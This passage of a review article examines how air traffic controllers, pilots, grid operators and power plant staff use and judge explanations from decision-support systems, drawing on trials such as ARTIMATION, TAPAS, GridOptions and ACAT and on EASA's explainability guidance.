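One suggestion from the trial is to let controllers set their preferred separation within safe limits. That would remove many disagreements that are only a matter of taste. The system could then explain its solution only when it is better than the controller's, which Westin and colleagues propose as the next step.

### Experts who preferred the plainest display

In a second European project, ARTIMATION, controllers judged explanations that showed much more of how an algorithm had searched for its answer. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 11 experts and 10 students in Toulouse. Seven of the experts were instructors, and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres. The tests took place between July and October 2022,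 according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

The system was a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths and scores each set by the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns. It then keeps mostly the best sets and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. Engineers choose the scoring rule, so they know far more about why the algorithm ranks one solution above another than they would with a neural network. The trial therefore provides little evidence about attribution scores for learned models.

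Participants saw the solution in three forms:

- The bare solution drew the new paths, numbered the turns in order and gave the minimum distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found paths that kept aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red areas where it had found paths that did not.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and included the solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

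For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds. They then drew the solution they would give and answered questions.

All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. They said the bare solution was straightforward and let them decide faster. Controllers warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard took so long to study that they might lose track of other traffic. Some objections concerned the advice itself. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while experienced controllers often spread the changes so that no single flight is disrupted too much. Experts also feared they might be unable to recover quickly when something went wrong if they had accepted someone else's solution.

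The heat map was also hard to read. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass safely only if another aircraft changes course enough, so the colour at one point depends on a decision about a different flight. The program blurs each path before adding it to the map, which makes the edges of the coloured areas approximate. But controllers were supposed to use those edges to judge how long they could wait before turning an aircraft.

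The extra detail did not improve reported understanding either. Participants rated the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" from 1 to 5. For easy conflicts, the averages were 4.33 for the bare solution, 4.33 for the heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard. For hard ones, all three averaged 3.44.

Hurter and colleagues call the bare solution a "black box", but it included the minimum distance, the number controllers most need to check a resolution. MAHALO showed a similar figure only in its most detailed display. The experts therefore rejected a map of the alternatives and a longer account of the solution, but they did not reject all supporting information. Their choice fits the argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify.

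Familiarity may also have influenced the experts, because the bare solution resembles tools they already use and they had little training with the others. Students were more open to the system. They liked how the heat map looked and that it let them devise their own solution, but when asked what they would use in future, six chose the bare solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard. When the system's solution differed from their own, students were the most likely to doubt theirs, while experts tended to assume theirs was better.

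Most participants saw little use for the system in conflicts between two aircraft and more in conflicts among three or more. But they considered the heat map and storyboard less suitable for complex traffic, so these explanations were best suited to the simpler conflicts, where controllers needed the least help.

### Two opposite results from the same trial

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the answers and brain recordings of the same 21 people. They left out the storyboard and compared the heat map with the bare solution. They report that the heat map reduced mental workload and made participants more willing to use the system, whatever their level of experience.

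The second finding conflicts with the 2024 report. Both papers combine the same two questionnaire items. These are the average ratings that Hurter and colleagues published, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What participants rated | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to go on using the display | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| Liking its design | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

Hurter and colleagues found the bare solution significantly more acceptable than the heat map across the whole sample (p = 0.033), but Cartocci and colleagues found a significant difference in favour of the heat map (p = 0.048). Both papers used the same people's answers about the same displays, so they can't both be right about the direction of the difference.

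The choice of scenarios does not explain the reversal. The 2024 paper analysed two scenarios for each display and the 2025 paper only one, but participants gave these two ratings once for each display, after finishing all its scenarios. The 2025 paper's tables don't show which display scored higher, because they omit the averages and the F statistic they give measures only the size of a difference relative to the variation in the answers, not its direction.

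Nearly all the averages in the earlier table are multiples of one ninth, such as 3.22, which is 29 divided by 9. Whole-number answers from 21, 11 or 10 people cannot average 3.22, so the table may describe only nine people, although the paper does not explain why it would. The paper's abstract also swaps the sizes of the two groups.

The project has published its data, so another team could recompute the averages. Until one does, the questionnaires are weak evidence for either display. The interviews are stronger evidence, because all 11 experts gave the same answer and the later paper also reports that experts favoured the bare solution.

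The workload result comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers calculated

workload index = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms. As mental effort increases, theta tends to rise and alpha to fall, so the index goes up. The index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of its variation, and differences between people accounted for most of the rest.

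A lower index could mean that the heat map made the conflict easier to understand, or that people examined the solution less carefully. Participants said in interviews that the heat map took longer to analyse, which doesn't fit easily with the first interpretation. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure speed, accuracy or errors, so they can't confirm that the lower workload improved anyone's decisions. They suggest elsewhere in the paper that such displays could reduce errors, which goes beyond this evidence.

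### Seeing what an action would do

Spanish staff in a third project, TAPAS, wanted to see the effects of a proposed solution more than the reasons for it. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-day simulations with operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service provider, but does not state how many people took part.

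The first simulation covered planning on the day before the flights. When too many aircraft are due to enter a sector, planners delay some of them on the ground. A learned system chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate it gave the reasons for each one. The planners found these explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to follow and more detailed than they needed. They could judge whether the reasons made sense but, as with any surrogate model, could not tell whether the system had used them.

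The planners asked instead for the effect on each sector, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. Some solutions dealt with several overloaded sectors together, and a planner had to accept or reject the whole package, a decision that an explanation for each flight does not help much with. The planners also said they already rely on CASA, an opaque algorithm that allocates delays across Europe, because they have seen it resolve overloads.

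In the second simulation, controllers managed live traffic in a sector near Madrid. The system predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and proposed changes of altitude, course or speed. Because controllers would have little time, the researchers did not explain how the model chose its actions. The display listed the aircraft in conflict, the time and separation at their closest approach, a severity score and the possible instructions, ranked by how likely they were to work.

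The controllers considered this sufficient. They tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict even if they would have chosen a different one, whereas the ARTIMATION experts had been reluctant to accept such solutions. Most said more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding in the time available. The controllers also found faults in the solutions without any explanation of the model. They wanted the solutions to stay within each aircraft's maximum altitude and to avoid holding up a flight that was due to descend, and they wanted to know when a diverted aircraft should return to its route.

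Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing the impact of a solution before deciding seems more valuable than an explanation. They relied on questionnaires, observation and discussions afterwards, which show what staff valued but not which display led to better decisions. Their conclusion is consistent with the experts' choice in ARTIMATION.

The controllers wanted explanations during training but seldom consulted them once they understood the system's approach. That is sensible as long as the system stays the same, but if the supplier retrains the model, the controllers may be relying on an understanding that no longer applies.

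Plans can also become too large to check quickly. Procter and colleagues showed UK controllers an agent called Falcon, which optimises the paths of many aircraft together and displays the complete plan. Controllers liked seeing the whole plan but found it "a lot to interpret". In a joint plan, one aircraft may turn because of a second, which turned because of a third, so the reason for a single turn may involve several flights. The controllers found Hawk, a simpler, rule-based agent, easier to follow.

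Seeing Falcon's and Hawk's displays did not automatically make the controllers trust the agents. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The display helped the controller notice a repeated weakness, so it was reasonable to trust the agents less. Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

### When controllers want reasons

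The trials all presented explanations while a conflict was still unresolved. In their interviews, Fennedy and colleagues described a busy sector in which a system proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, and asked for which of the eleven purposes the controllers would want an explanation. The answers included these:

| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation, of 8 |
|---|---|
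| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning a new strategy from the system | 6 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Settling a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Confirming advice that matched their own view | 1 |

Demand for explanations was highest for reports and conversations with supervisors, the two purposes that controllers ranked as least important to their work. Safety mattered more to them, but a controller can often judge it from how close the aircraft will come to each other, without an explanation. The other two tasks require reasons, and controllers usually have more time for them.

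One controller saw no need for an explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another thought an explanation could completely change the decision. Five of the eight didn't want an explanation when they doubted a new system, and one of the five said that anyone who distrusts the system will doubt its explanations too. These answers were about an imagined system, and the same people might behave differently with real traffic on the screen.

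Reports need higher fidelity than a live display, because after an incident nobody can protect the aircraft by checking the advice. Yet two of the controllers hoped an AI system could write the report in a way that protected them. Such a report would give the controller a plausible account but could mislead the investigator.

Designers have begun to build tools for reviewing an agent's decisions after the event. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes a timeline that lets an instructor move backwards and forwards through the agent's decisions. For each conflict, it shows how the agent classified the situation, which strategy it chose from a ranked list and how the aircraft's plan changed. Because the agent follows explicit strategies, the timeline can draw on the agent's records, without a second model to infer the reasons. An instructor could use it to find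 where one resolution caused the next conflict.

In live control, a controller may have very little time to read an explanation. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a rule-based tool whose proposals expire after 30 seconds. The tool tests each manoeuvre as if it began immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and labels it conflict-free only if all three versions are clear. A controller who sees that label therefore knows that a short hesitation will not make the advice unsafe. Someone doing nothing else could read about 120 words in 30 seconds, but a controller also needs part of that time to instruct the pilot.

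### Pilots choosing where to land

Pilots who can't reach their planned destination have to choose another airport to divert to. In July 2000, the landing gear on a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover did not fully retract, and the extra drag increased fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed just short of the runway. A system that recommends an airport could help in such a case, but pilots may focus on that airport and overlook something the system did not account for.

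Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared recommendations with a different kind of help in a study of 32 professional pilots. All the pilots had a map and a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. They used one of four versions of the system:

- A basic version without AI.
- A version that recommended up to three airports after an emergency and marked in yellow or red any criteria an airport barely met or failed.
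- A version that made no recommendations but marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight.
- A combination of the continuous hints with recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the proposed airport and looking for reasons to accept it. They expected continuous hints to let pilots reason forwards from the facts to a choice, as airline training teaches. They also expected the hints to reduce overreliance but slow pilots down.

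Continuous support helped pilots think further beyond the system's limits. For example, a pilot who already knows the surrounding airports may think of a factor that the software leaves out. When the researchers added recommendations to the hints, pilots also decided faster, although their forward reasoning could still be interrupted. Pilots' comments suggested that they mainly wanted help gathering information quickly.

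This result suggests a way to avoid part of the timing problem. If a pilot learns during a quiet hour that one airport has a strong crosswind and another a short runway, a later recommendation needs less explanation. The pilot can also check these hints easily because they concern runways and weather, not the model. Controllers have fewer quiet periods, but early warnings about aircraft pairs likely to need attention could help them in a similar way.

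Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, tested how the amount of explanation affects pilots' trust in an advisory system. The system, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, and suggests alternate airports. Eighteen pilots used it in an Airbus A320 simulator, in two groups, one of which received more detailed explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the system. The only exception was in the second session, when the group with more detail was more likely to feel that it had enough information to trust the system appropriately.

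With 18 pilots in two groups, only a large difference would have been easy to detect. Higher trust would not necessarily have been an improvement, because pilots should trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it is not. A questionnaire about trust in general can't measure whether they do. Ternus argues that using the system regularly on ordinary flights would help, because pilots could compare its advice with what happens on those flights before they need it in an emergency.

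DLR has since run a larger trial, in which 21 commercial pilots flew simulated flights with an assistant called AIR-DA between 29 September and 30 October 2025 (DLR, 2025). AIR-DA helps pilots follow instructions from air traffic control. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* names Collins Aerospace and Boeing as the developers. One of the study's main questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. The researchers also examined how the assistant affected pilots' workload and awareness of the situation.

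### Testing with wrong advice

An explanation matters most when the advice is wrong, but the trials with controllers provide little evidence about wrong advice. MAHALO compared advice that matched controllers' habits with advice that did not. Its advisories differed in style and margin, and the experimenters did not deliberately include unsafe ones. In ARTIMATION, participants drew their own solutions after seeing the system's, but neither report uses the drawings to count errors that people caught or missed.

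TAPAS came closest, because in some runs the researchers made the system malfunction while it was resolving conflicts on its own. The controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues caution that they expected this from well-trained controllers. The controllers also worried that years of monitoring would erode their skills. Noticing that a system has stopped working properly is also easier than noticing one plausible but unsafe advisory among many good ones. The researchers didn't compare runs with and without explanations, so the result doesn't show that the display helped.

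A better trial would hide a few unsafe advisories among sound ones and compare how often controllers accept them with and without an explanation. A standard formula estimates how many wrong advisories each condition needs:

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong advisories that controllers accept without and with the explanation. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an explanation halved overreliance from 40% to 20%, the trial would need about 80 wrong advisories in each condition, or about 350 if overreliance fell only to 30%. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, which is optimistic when one controller makes several.

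MAHALO gave each of its 32 controllers 18 advisories. If two of these had been unsafe, one with an explanation and one without, the researchers would have had only 32 responses to each kind. They could have included more unsafe advisories, but controllers who meet frequent errors soon become suspicious, and their behaviour would then be poor evidence of how controllers respond to a system that is nearly always right.

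Routine training could provide more data. If a centre with 100 controllers hid four unsafe advisories in each person's annual simulator sessions, two with explanations and two without, it would collect 200 responses to each kind in a year. Two years would provide enough data to detect the smaller effect. Instructors could then review the unsafe advisories each controller missed, giving controllers feedback they rarely get from live traffic.

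## Studies with grid and power plant operators

Grid operators can test most proposals in a power-flow simulation before acting on them. Operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, call such a calculation a *study*. It covers both the immediate loadings and those that would follow a further failure.

### An overload missing from the forecast

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and talked with four of them. They tested ideas about the grid mainly by running studies. In one incident, the loading of a branch (a line or transformer) rose to 110% of its limit. The senior operator kept watching and began to prepare a backup plan. At 120%, the alarms confirmed that he had to act. He ran studies of two ways to reroute the power and rejected both because neither relieved the overload enough. Paying power producers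 to change their output would have taken too long. He then tried isolating a section of the grid, and the study showed that this would clear the overload but sacrifice N-1 security (the ability to withstand the failure of any one component). He accepted that risk for a short time while he arranged for two producers to adjust their output.

If a learned adviser had recommended one of the two rejected actions, SHAP might have given a completely faithful explanation that attributed the advice mostly to the overloaded branch, and the action would still have failed. A list of the inputs that influenced a recommendation doesn't predict how the action will affect the grid, so the operator can't check it against a power-flow calculation. A study provides that prediction, whether the suggestion came from a colleague or a neural network, and the operator can try another action if the first one fails.

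However, a study can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. The forecast had shown no overload, but the operator later found that one producer had declared an output of 0 MW while delivering 70 MW. If an adviser and a simulator both start from the same wrong forecast, checking one against the other will not reveal the error.

Planning tools also tend to screen actions with a faster, simplified calculation called the DC approximation. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a plan with no overloads by this calculation may still have problems with voltage, stability or the grid's protection equipment.

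### Consequences instead of reasons

TenneT has built the operators' own check into a planning tool called GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in one part of the 110 kV grid. Operators use it in the evening, when they examine whether the next day's forecast flows are safe.

The tool first uses the DC approximation to calculate line loadings for every permitted arrangement of the substations in every hour. Planning the day then becomes a route-finding problem. Each stop on the route is one arrangement at one hour, and moving to the next stop has a cost:

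cost = w₁ · loading + w₂ · switching actions + w₃ · open couplers + …

A coupler is the switch that joins two busbars in a substation. The program picks the weights w at random, finds the best route through the day for those weights, and repeats this with other weights so that the plans reflect different priorities. It keeps about 20 to 30 plans that differ in which substations they use and when. It then runs each plan through the full simulator that TenneT already uses in its operations, and the operator's screen shows the loadings from that simulation.

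For each plan, a table lists the highest loading in every hour, in normal operation and after a single failure, with warnings in yellow and red. It also shows how many substations to change and how many couplers are open. The operator can open a second table with the loading of each element, and a drawing of the switching actions in the style of the control system's diagrams. The display resembles the bare solution that air traffic controllers preferred, with little added beyond the figures needed to check it.

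This process uses no neural network, although its developers call the tool AI-based. It therefore hardly raises the question of whether an explanation matches the model, which made the distilled grid controller hard to interpret. But a learned adviser could use the same kind of display. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guides a search for switching actions. The operator sees each action's likely outcome, with an analysis of further failures, and makes the final decision.

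In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) classify GridOptions as *evaluative AI*, which means it gives evidence for and against several options instead of asking the operator to accept or reject one. They expect this to reduce both overreliance and underreliance. This is plausible because an operator who has to choose among plans can't simply agree with the system, but all the plans may share the same flaw.

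A table of options also leaves the operator wondering whether the program has overlooked a better one. GridOptions may well have overlooked one, because it samples its weights at random. Groeneveld and colleagues have developed a method that searches all the permitted plans, which is feasible because operators want few changes in a day. With at most three changes, there are only 2,048 ways (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771) to divide 24 hours into blocks with a constant arrangement. For each division, the method finds the arrangements that keep the worst loading lowest.

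The result is the complete set of plans that no other permitted plan beats. One plan beats another if it is better on at least one of four measures and no worse on the rest: worst loading after a failure, open couplers, number of changes, and hours away from the normal arrangement. For a very congested day on the Dutch grid, finding this set took less than three minutes once the load-flow calculations were ready. An operator could then ask whether any plan achieves a lower loading with the same amount of switching and get a definite answer, which neither a study of one action nor an attribution score provides. The answer depends on the DC approximation and holds only for the forecast and arrangements the program started with.

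TenneT uses GridOptions in its control room, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator has deployed in a control room. In October 2025, Koster described it as still at an early stage of development. Operators consulted it to compare its plans with their own judgement. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%, but that grid companies still use switching very little for this purpose.

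NESO, the company that operates Great Britain's electricity system, counted 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology optimisation tools that are partly developed and operational. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators. Many of the people who make the final decision may therefore never see the tool's screen and only get an explanation from a colleague.

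### How TenneT's operators rated the tool

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a control-room evaluation of GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were all senior operators. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about AI tools and worked through eleven small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours and opening the drawing of a substation. The evaluators recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, with help or not at all.

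Three of the eight operators then came back for a second session with broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. The evaluators chose two for doing very well in the first session and the third for doing less well.

| Measure | Operators | Average score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the eleven tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

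Four operators completed everything without help. Two others had a question about the substation drawings, and the remaining two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three operators rated the tool's usability. Among the favourable qualities, they gave the lowest marks, 3 to 4 out of 5, to how well its parts fitted together. In the questionnaire, the group reported little experience with AI tools, was neutral about relying on them and disagreed about how much transparency it needed.

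In the recordings of the second session, operators looked for a justification by comparing loadings before and after a plan, as they would in a study of their own. They began with the plan that changes nothing, found the hours with overloads and opened the detailed table to see which elements were affected. They then added the alternative plans, picked one and checked the same tables to see what it did to those elements. Some skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the plan involved.

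A workload of zero from all three raters suggests that the test was too easy to measure workload. Viebahn helped to build the tool, and operators may rate a colleague's product more generously. The trust score measures confidence in AI tools generally, not in particular plans. However, the eight people tested are the whole user group, so the task results are a solid finding about TenneT's senior operators, though perhaps not about operators elsewhere.

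Koster recorded sharper complaints from operators about the forecasts that GridOptions depends on. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and were often out of date by the time an operator needed them. They also didn't show why a problem would occur, so operators had to work that out from weather reports, market prices and maintenance schedules, switching between separate systems. They wanted an explanation of what was happening on the grid, such as a producer delivering power it had not declared, more than an explanation of the software.

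### A recommender that its user did not trust

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) studied an early prototype called ACAT at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. ACAT recommends what to do when the loss of one piece of equipment would push the grid beyond its limits. An algorithm compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out the steps to reach one of them. A neural network trained on simulated failures then looks for new problems that those steps might cause. The operator sees a text listing the actions and where to take them.

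The study had a single participant, whom the researchers describe as a representative expert user. Over three part-days in a replica control room, he worked through seven scenarios on a standard 118-bus test grid, each with and without ACAT. He had one console that represented the real grid, another for experimenting, and a manual that listed deadlines and permitted actions. For example, if losing a line would pull the voltage at any point on the grid below 0.92 of its normal value, he had 15 minutes to correct it. If it would fall below 0.90, he could disconnect customers to prevent a collapse.

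After each trial, he rated his trust in ACAT, or in the manual if he hadn't used ACAT, on a five-point scale for reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every count, with averages of 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and 3.00 to 3.33 for the manual. One of his lowest ratings, 1.86, was for understanding how ACAT would help with the decisions he had to make.

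The researchers measured the participant's workload with a questionnaire and a chest harness that recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less under mental effort. His questionnaire answers were similar with and without ACAT. The heartbeat data suggested more effort with ACAT in four of the six scenarios they could analyse, although in one of the four only some of the measures agreed.

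ACAT's effect on his solutions was mixed. In one scenario he took about twice as long with ACAT but changed the grid half as much, which is better because every change costs money or adds risk. He had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain the better solution. In four of the seven scenarios, he made larger changes with ACAT than without.

He asked for practical changes to ACAT. It identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. It recommended disconnecting customers too often and raising generation too rarely, and it never proposed switching lines or starting idle power stations. When it recommended disconnecting customers, it omitted related information he needed, such as reactive power. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself.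 Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust if its recommendations conflict with normal practice.

Two of the scenarios also show how a simulation check can fail. In one, the participant found a plan on the trial console that removed every violation. On the console representing the real grid, he left out one step because he was confident the rest would be enough, and some violations remained. In the hardest scenario, where one more failure might have caused a blackout, the contingency analysis software could not find a solution, so he had only the manual and, in one of the two trials, ACAT. An explanation that relies on the simulator may therefore be unavailable in the emergencies where operators most need it.

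These ratings come from one participant, so they cannot represent operators in general. He was also new to the test grid, whereas operators normally know their own area thoroughly. The usability faults are more reliable evidence, because anyone who knows substations by name would have the same trouble with bus numbers.

### Explaining a fault in a power plant

Power plant staff often have no simulated action to check, because their first task is to find out what has gone wrong. Four or five operators run a 900 MW coal unit at Boxberg in eastern Germany. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built for this unit, which detects unusual conditions and explains them in several ways.

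The detector is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. The researchers trained it on sensor data from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The difference between each reading and its reproduction measures how unusual the situation is. Most of the explanations use the same differences.

| Explanation | Source | What an operator can check it against |
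|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of differences | The logbook of past repairs |
| Signal contributions | Each sensor's share of the total difference | The equipment itself |
| Expected and actual trend | The network's reproduction next to the reading | The limits set in the control system |
| Related alarms | The alarm log for the same period | The existing alarm screens |

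In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each during a training day. Their experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. The operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave the signal contributions the top rating, because the control room can use them to decide where to send a colleague to look. Most also gave the top rating to the trend comparison, which they currently have to make by looking up the configured limits by hand. The alarms were rated well too, because they saved operators time finding information that was already available. Similar past cases were useful mainly when someone had already found the cause of the earlier fault.

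The operators also suggested translating the coded sensor names, which younger colleagues can't always read, and summarising the charts in a short text. The researchers added both afterwards, so the operators never rated them. A template with fixed rules produces the text, for example by calling a score "very high" when it passes a threshold, which leaves little room for the invented reasons a language model might add.

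These explanations come directly from the detector's calculation, so they have good fidelity, but the part with the largest contribution may not be the faulty one. Suppose an autoencoder monitors the wind, load and flow in the export example and always returns the nearest state in which flow equals wind minus load. The flow meter sticks at 50 MW while wind is 400 MW and load is 100 MW. The nearest consistent state has wind at about 317 MW, load at 183 MW and flow at 133 MW. Each reading differs from its reproduction by 83 MW, so the chart would give all three sensors an equal share, and the expected trend for wind would be wrong by 83 MW. A field operator who inspected all three sensors would find the fault, but one who trusted the expected wind would look for it in the wrong place.

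Dix and colleagues say they wanted to give operators insight into the state of the plant as well as explain the model, and the ratings suggest that operators valued this insight. A chart that points to one coal mill gives them something to inspect. The operators also all agreed that the system should only raise alerts and never intervene by itself.

The operators were warier of an "object" button for marking an alert as false. The researchers planned to retrain the detector on this feedback, and the operators worried that a colleague who clicked the button habitually would make it miss real faults.

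### Advice that nobody tested

None of these studies measured how often operators accept wrong advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never proposed a poor plan in the GridOptions evaluation. At Boxberg, the explanations were meant to help operators tell real faults from false alarms, but the researchers asked for opinions about the dashboard and did not have operators sort alerts. The dashboard ran on exported data, so nobody had used it during a shift.

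The American participant solved every scenario without disconnecting customers, against ACAT's repeated advice. He recognised the advice as poor because it went against standard practice, so his success is weak evidence that operators would recognise poor advice that looks normal.

Interviews and ratings are a good way to find obstacles. They revealed the bus numbers, coded sensor names and outdated forecasts, any of which could make a faithful explanation useless. They can also show which information operators look for first. But operators can be misled even by a chart they find absolutely helpful.

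TenneT could run a better test with its current staff. By the formula used for air traffic trials, detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 20% takes about 80 wrong plans in each condition. Each of eight operators would review ten wrong plans with the detailed load-flow tables and ten without, spread over enough planning exercises that nobody comes to expect them. The errors should be ones the simulator would also make, such as when a producer declares 0 MW but delivers 70 MW, because a plan that visibly overloads a line would be too easy to spot.

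### More time, but less certainty

Grid operators usually have more time for an explanation than air traffic controllers, who may have a few minutes or less. TenneT's operators accept a wait of about an hour for GridOptions because they do this work the evening before. Even the urgent deadlines in the American manual were 15 and 30 minutes. A grid operator can therefore usually read a table of options, question it and run a study, which a controller with a conflict on the screen can't do.

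Grid operators have time to study an explanation mostly when the facts are still uncertain. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how forecasts become more reliable as an event approaches, while the time to act on them runs out. During a live overload, Koster saw operators concentrate entirely on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only the bar chart of line loadings. An explanation at that moment would have to be about as short as one for an air traffic controller.

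Koster and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of support for each stage. When planning for the next day, the operator would compare several forecasts and test whether a plan made for one also works under another. Later, the operator would prepare a series of backup actions. In an emergency, the operator would limit the search to one region and a few minutes of computing to get a plan that can be carried out immediately. The proposed interface would also let operators question and redirect the search, whereas GridOptions today only presents its results. Koster and colleagues developed the interface with TenneT's engineers and researchers because operators did not have time to take part.

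Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that air traffic staff who balance traffic between sectors can start up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time to review a recommendation. Power plant operators, by contrast, may have a quiet shift for hours and then must respond immediately to a fault. Boxberg's operators valued having the related alarms beside the anomaly because they didn't have to search for them while responding.

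## What regulators ask for and what has been accepted on test results

The studies of grid and power plant operators did not measure how often operators accept wrong advice, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a learned model that advises them needs other evidence. That evidence covers the model's explanations and its performance in tests and in service, and aviation regulators have written detailed guidance on both. Pilots and weather forecasters already rely on a few systems that give them no reasons.

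### EASA's objectives

EASA's current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper, has 19 objectives on explainability and many more on data, training and testing. EASA puts the test evidence first and calls explainability "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance, so a good explanation can't make up for failed tests.

The explanation a user needs depends on the system's role. A conflict-detection tool that only predicts climbs more accurately does not change the controller's work, so the controller needs no new explanation. A pilot using a system that recommends a diversion airport does need explanations, because the pilot has to make a decision with it. EASA names five attributes of a good explanation for systems of this kind.

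| Attribute | What the developer must ensure | What EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | The user perceives it correctly, understands it during the task and can act on it |
| Relevance | The user can judge whether the advice is appropriate | It may include the goal, the data sources, the weight of each factor and any trade-offs |
| Level of detail | The detail suits the task, the situation and the user | It is short when time is critical and fuller when workload is low |
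| Timing | The explanation comes when the user needs it | It comes before, during or after the action, with more on request |
| Validity | The explanation is valid | Nothing |

The first four attributes concern intelligibility and whether the user can check the advice. Validity is the closest to fidelity, but EASA gives it one sentence and suggests no way to demonstrate it. A careful developer could plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the explanations reveal it, or change the input that an explanation cites and rerun the model. But a developer could also report just that experts found the explanations convincing, which would only show that the explanations are plausible.

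EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations. But those users may also be the most likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and a shorter explanation gives them less chance to notice the error.

EASA wants developers and investigators to have explanation methods that link inputs to outputs and help find bias and unintended behaviour. Its illustrative examples include saliency maps and local approximations such as LIME. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Developers are therefore free to adopt better methods, but two suppliers could support the same claim with evidence of very different quality.

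EASA is more specific about recordings, which should start no later than the system itself and contain enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. An investigator who has the recorded inputs and the same version of the model can test an explanation directly by changing one input and rerunning the decision. EASA also wants the system to indicate its confidence and to monitor whether its inputs stay within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the developer has shown that the system works.

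### Aviation rules still in preparation

The concept paper is guidance. EASA published its first formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general standards to existing aviation regulations.

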